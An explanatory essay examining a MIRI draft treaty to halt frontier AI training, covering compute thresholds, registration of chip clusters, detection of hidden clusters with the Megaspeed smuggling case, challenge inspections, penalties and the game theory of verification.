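By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but bans further training of them above 10^23 FLOP. The agency could also make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

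### Registering every cluster

The treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A milder treaty could set the limit at 10^26 FLOP, which 1,600 H100s would also need two years to reach. Clusters up to that size could then stay off the register, leaving far fewer sites to watch.

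Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member must find its clusters, gather them into declared sites and send the agency a register. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. The member must update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working until the agency certifies their destruction, which stops an operator from reporting working chips as broken and using them elsewhere.

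Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The agency would follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. Inspectors would monitor what the chips do there, and operators would have to switch off any chips the agency couldn't monitor well enough.

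### Finding what nobody registered

Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The times in this table assume H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Chips in the hidden cluster | How hard to find | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
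| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |

The draft's limit would be hard to enforce, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break it in a month and might escape detection. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to enforce, because breaking it within a year would take nearly 8,000 chips, close to the size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find. Koopmanschap and Barten give a similar estimate, but only for clusters that nobody tries to hide.

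A search would start with paperwork. Governments can require owners to report their clusters, and can compare the reports with chip makers' sales and customs records:

chips unaccounted for = chips delivered − chips registered − chips certified as destroyed

The number of chips unaccounted for will never be zero, because the draft allows small sets of chips to stay off the register and some records will be wrong. If the records cover four million chips, a 1% error is 40,000 chips, which is more than enough for a secret cluster. The calculation can show that chips are missing and who last had them, but not where they are now.

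Satellite pictures can reveal a new building with large cooling units and its own substation, and infrared images can show that it gives off heat day and night. Electricity records may show a steady demand for power. These methods work best on big sites. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about one megawatt, roughly as much as a large office building, and satellite images would not reveal it if it were inside a working factory.

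For smaller sites, governments would depend more on people. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit agents, and police can interview the technicians who build data centres. The MIRI draft also tries to protect whistleblowers. Members must offer them and their families asylum or similar protection, secrecy clauses in whistleblowers' contracts don't apply, and a state that mistreats them violates the treaty. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but noted that governments might see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

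Many methods of finding an undeclared cluster work only if the host government wants to find it. A willing government can search a company's premises and read its electricity bills. If the government runs the secret project itself, it controls the police, the customs office and perhaps the power company, so other countries have to rely on satellites, spies and defectors.

Undeclared training runs would be harder to find if they were spread across many small sites, because each site could look ordinary. The draft counts chips as one cluster if their owners network them to work together, so splitting up the chips wouldn't make a run legal. The draft would also restrict research on methods for training across sites. Slow connections between sites waste some of the computing power, and every extra site requires more equipment and more people who know about it. Inspectors would therefore be more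 likely to discover such a network through purchase records or an informer than by looking at buildings.

### The Megaspeed dispute

Investigators have already tried some of these methods on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. The US suspects it of helping to get Nvidia's chips into China without the licence required to export the most advanced AI chips there. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 chips. American officials noticed that these imports didn't match the capacity of the data centres the company had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*.

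The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June federal agents checked Megaspeed's premises and interviewed an executive, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The agents worked with local law enforcement, CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open 17 months after the visit.

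Nvidia also carried out its own counts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises what the news agency Bloomberg found:

- In November 2025 Nvidia said that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said that it had checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware, but not how many chips were there.
- Nvidia told the US government that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.
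- Nvidia's figure for chips sold to Megaspeed through other companies was 50,000 too low.
- Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Malaysia's trade records for that November list at least 17,544 GB300 chips, an Nvidia model, among Megaspeed's imports.

A physical count can show whether particular chips were in a building on a given day, but it can't show that none are missing unless the inspector knows how many there should be. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through server makers and distributors, so it had to rely partly on other companies' figures. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had earlier asked Dell and Super Micro to check that their customers in South-East Asia still had the servers they had bought. An error of 50,000 chips is serious, because that many chips as fast as H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

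Operators can also move chips after inspectors have counted them. Tom's Hardware describes smugglers removing chips from servers after an inspection, and an accusation that the Chinese company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres to pass audits before shipping the chips onward. Nuclear plants can deceive IAEA inspectors in a similar way by borrowing material for the day of a visit. Serial numbers would stop an operator from presenting the same chips at two warehouses, and cameras and seals could detect later removals.

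In November 2026, filings placed servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre tied to Megaspeed's founder (TechSpot, *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center*, 2026). The manufacturer, Gigabyte, replied that it had shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). Matching a server to its shipping record can show that it moved, which counting servers in Malaysia could not, though here it doesn't prove who sent the server on to China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary went on to other countries.

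Even if inspectors counted every chip and found it where its owner said it was, the count wouldn't show who was using it. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models in data centres there and take the models home (Fortune 2025, citing The Wall Street Journal).

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that non-US cloud companies must use its software to prove where their chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. That should catch careless smuggling and give inspectors an up-to-date list of chip locations. It is less likely to catch a determined government, since Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get round remote checks, for example by not updating the chips' built-in software. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, feared that the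 smuggling his agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton.

### Who can demand an inspection

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed who decides whether an inspection goes ahead. Any member may request one, but their draft treaty's Executive Council must approve it unanimously. At first, the council would consist only of the US and China.

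Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it, and the accused state has no vote. Under the MIRI draft, China and the US could each veto inspections on their own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues reason that neither power would join without control over the treaty. They are probably right, but the veto would let the two countries that could most easily hide a large project keep inspectors out. Barring the accused state from voting would be a simple improvement.

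As a partial remedy, the draft would have the US and China each run their own verification effort, with access to everything the agency knows, and each could treat the other's veto of an inspection as a sign of guilt. But a government refused an inspection would then have to choose between doing nothing and imposing penalties based on suspicion.

Once the council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site, compared with up to five days under the chemical treaty. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. A developer could still delete its logs or send the model out over a network, but it could hardly remove the hardware. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of about 130 kilograms each, which together weigh more than 160 tonnes. A challenge inspection could therefore establish quite reliably that a hidden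 cluster exists, though perhaps not what it was used for. Under this draft, proof that the cluster exists is enough, since an unregistered cluster is already a violation.

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on one member's territory.

### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University in Sweden, proposed in June 2026 that inspections should not require an accusation. A permanent monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any readings companies volunteer. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection. Members could still request inspections, and the largest sites would also get routine visits.

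Automatic triggers would avoid much of what has deterred states from using the chemical treaty's procedure, because no government has to accuse another or reveal its sources. But it is hard to decide how unusual the data must be to trigger an inspection. Suppose the network monitors 10,000 large electricity users, five of which hide a cluster. If it detects 80% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1% of all other sites, it will flag about 104 sites, only four of which hide a cluster. Inspectors who visited 20 of the flagged sites at random would find less than one hidden cluster on average.

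Inspectors would do much better to visit only sites with a second, unrelated warning sign, such as chip purchases missing from the register. If that sign also appears at 1% of innocent sites, only about one false alarm will remain. The network would also need data that the suspect can't falsify. A government that controls its own power grid could invent the figures for a secret site, and the companies that volunteer readings will mostly be those with nothing to hide.

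Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their design on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states nearly always relied on the states' own inspectors. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, and these inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as those sent by states. These figures are good evidence of what governments have been willing to sign, but they don't show which arrangements caught violators.

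The MIRI draft combines both types, with an international agency alongside American and Chinese inspectors. It also makes the trigger partly automatic, because a suspect site can come before the council through analysis by the agency's staff, without any state making an accusation. The inspection would still need American and Chinese consent.

### Penalties

A member accused of a violation must explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical treaty allows. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The council decides by consensus here too, so it could hardly penalise the US or China.

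Cutting off the supply of chips is probably the most practical penalty, because so few companies make them. In late November 2026 Nvidia told its suppliers to halt all server shipments while it rechecked compliance with export rules, according to a Nikkei Asia report described in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*. A supplier can evidently act fast, but the penalty would affect the violator slowly because chips already delivered keep working, typically for a few years. China also makes some of its own chips.

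Scher and colleagues mention two faster options that they left out of the draft. Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences, or the US and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters. Either would take effect at once, but each government could then cripple the other's economy in an unrelated quarrel, and hackers would have an obvious target.

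Sanctions take time and sometimes fail, as they did with North Korea. Suspending a violator's rights is a weak penalty unless membership is valuable. The draft is stronger than most treaties in this respect, because only members may own AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its clusters. A government that has decided to race for superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply, and force would then be the other members' remaining option.

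Under the draft, any member may take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence of a serious violation. These actions should be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, and the council reviews them only afterwards. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and members promise not to retaliate. The draft also treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A member could therefore bomb a data centre over a training run of 2×10^24 FLOP, which is less compute than DeepSeek used for a model that anyone can now download.

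Scher and colleagues reply that governments would consider such attacks anyway, and that written conditions make both the threat and its limits clearer. They cite the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Members can agree among themselves not to retaliate, but that agreement would not bind a country outside the treaty. An attack on a data centre in the US or China could also start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat is credible mainly against weaker countries. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as one precedent, but those strikes left inspectors not knowing where Iran's uranium was, even though they damaged its enrichment plants. Bombing a data centre would likewise destroy the chips but not copies of the model elsewhere.

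### Catching a violation in time

A penalty deters only if other states can detect the violation and respond before the violator has what it wanted. Let G be the gain from completing a forbidden run, L the loss if others stop it in time and punish the violator, and p the chance that they do. Cheating pays if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the gain from cheating undetected is four times the loss from being caught, the chance of detection must be at least 80% to make cheating unattractive. If a government believes that superintelligence would give it lasting dominance and values this at 20 times the loss, the chance of detection must exceed 95%. No method of finding hidden clusters is known to be that reliable.

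Governments may not see the choice this way. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Their claim is easiest to defend if both governments believe uncontrolled AI would harm the winner of the race too. Each would then prefer restraint as long as it expected the other to hold back, and verification would only have to reassure each side that the other was complying. If either thinks it could win safely, it has a reason to cheat, and verification has to be good enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues assume that governments will come to see the race as one that both sides lose. The American officials quoted earlier, who want to keep the country's lead, evidently don't see it that way yet.

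In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of the most advanced AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. They include deployment, whereas the MIRI draft concentrates on training and research. Audits of what companies do with finished models would help if the danger lay in how those models were used, but they wouldn't reveal an undeclared cluster.

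The MIRI draft's deadlines are short for a treaty, but its training limit of 10^24 FLOP is so low that they may still be too long. If a state first asks for an explanation, up to five days pass before the council considers an inspection, and the host then has 24 hours to open the site. In those six days, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform two runs of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 would need 29 days for one run, so inspectors would arrive in time only if someone noticed the cluster within about three weeks of the start. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, inspectors following the same procedure would have months to spare before a cluster of 10,000 finished a run of that size.

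Scher and colleagues deal with this partly by making an undeclared cluster a violation from the day it exists. Building a data centre takes much longer than a training run, which leaves more time to detect it through satellite images and purchase records. At registered sites, only inspectors already present could stop a seven-hour run.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that inspectors would be spies. The agency would give both the US and China everything it learns, including the register of every cluster, and its staff could examine the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. To limit spying, the draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices, requires the agency to log access to sensitive data, and allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at military sites. Scher and colleagues accept that some secrets may leak and think the danger of superintelligence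 justifies the risk. Rivals would have less use for stolen training methods during a halt, but those methods would become extremely valuable if the treaty collapsed.

Others object that the treaty would concentrate power. Governments would track chips and researchers, and two of them would control the system. The council could amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. The reply is that superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control, which would be worse. Scher and colleagues would also narrowly limit each authority's powers and let more countries join the council. These points favour the treaty over an unregulated race, but smaller countries might reasonably prefer a treaty that has milder limits and gives them a vote.

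Some states will stay out of a treaty, which would weaken any halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the US alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, also argues that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work. Under the draft treaty, members would deny outsiders chips and chip-making equipment, and let them rent computing power only at monitored sites. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, poses a diplomatic problem because China wouldn't accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which the IAEA inspects it although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

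Better algorithms are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer four years from now could match today's run of 10^24 FLOP with about 1.2×10^22 FLOP, close to the level below which the draft requires no monitoring. The threshold for clusters would also have to fall, and inspectors would eventually have to check home computers.

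To prevent this, the draft bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But a small group could develop a better algorithm with little equipment and no building that could be photographed. A milder treaty could avoid the ban by regularly lowering its thresholds, but inspectors would then have to watch more sites each year.

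When Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, they judged that the models of August 2025 couldn't obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and leave ordinary use largely alone. By November 2026, METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress. If existing models can do the forbidden research, inspectors would also have to check what people ask the models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive measures and might be impossible.
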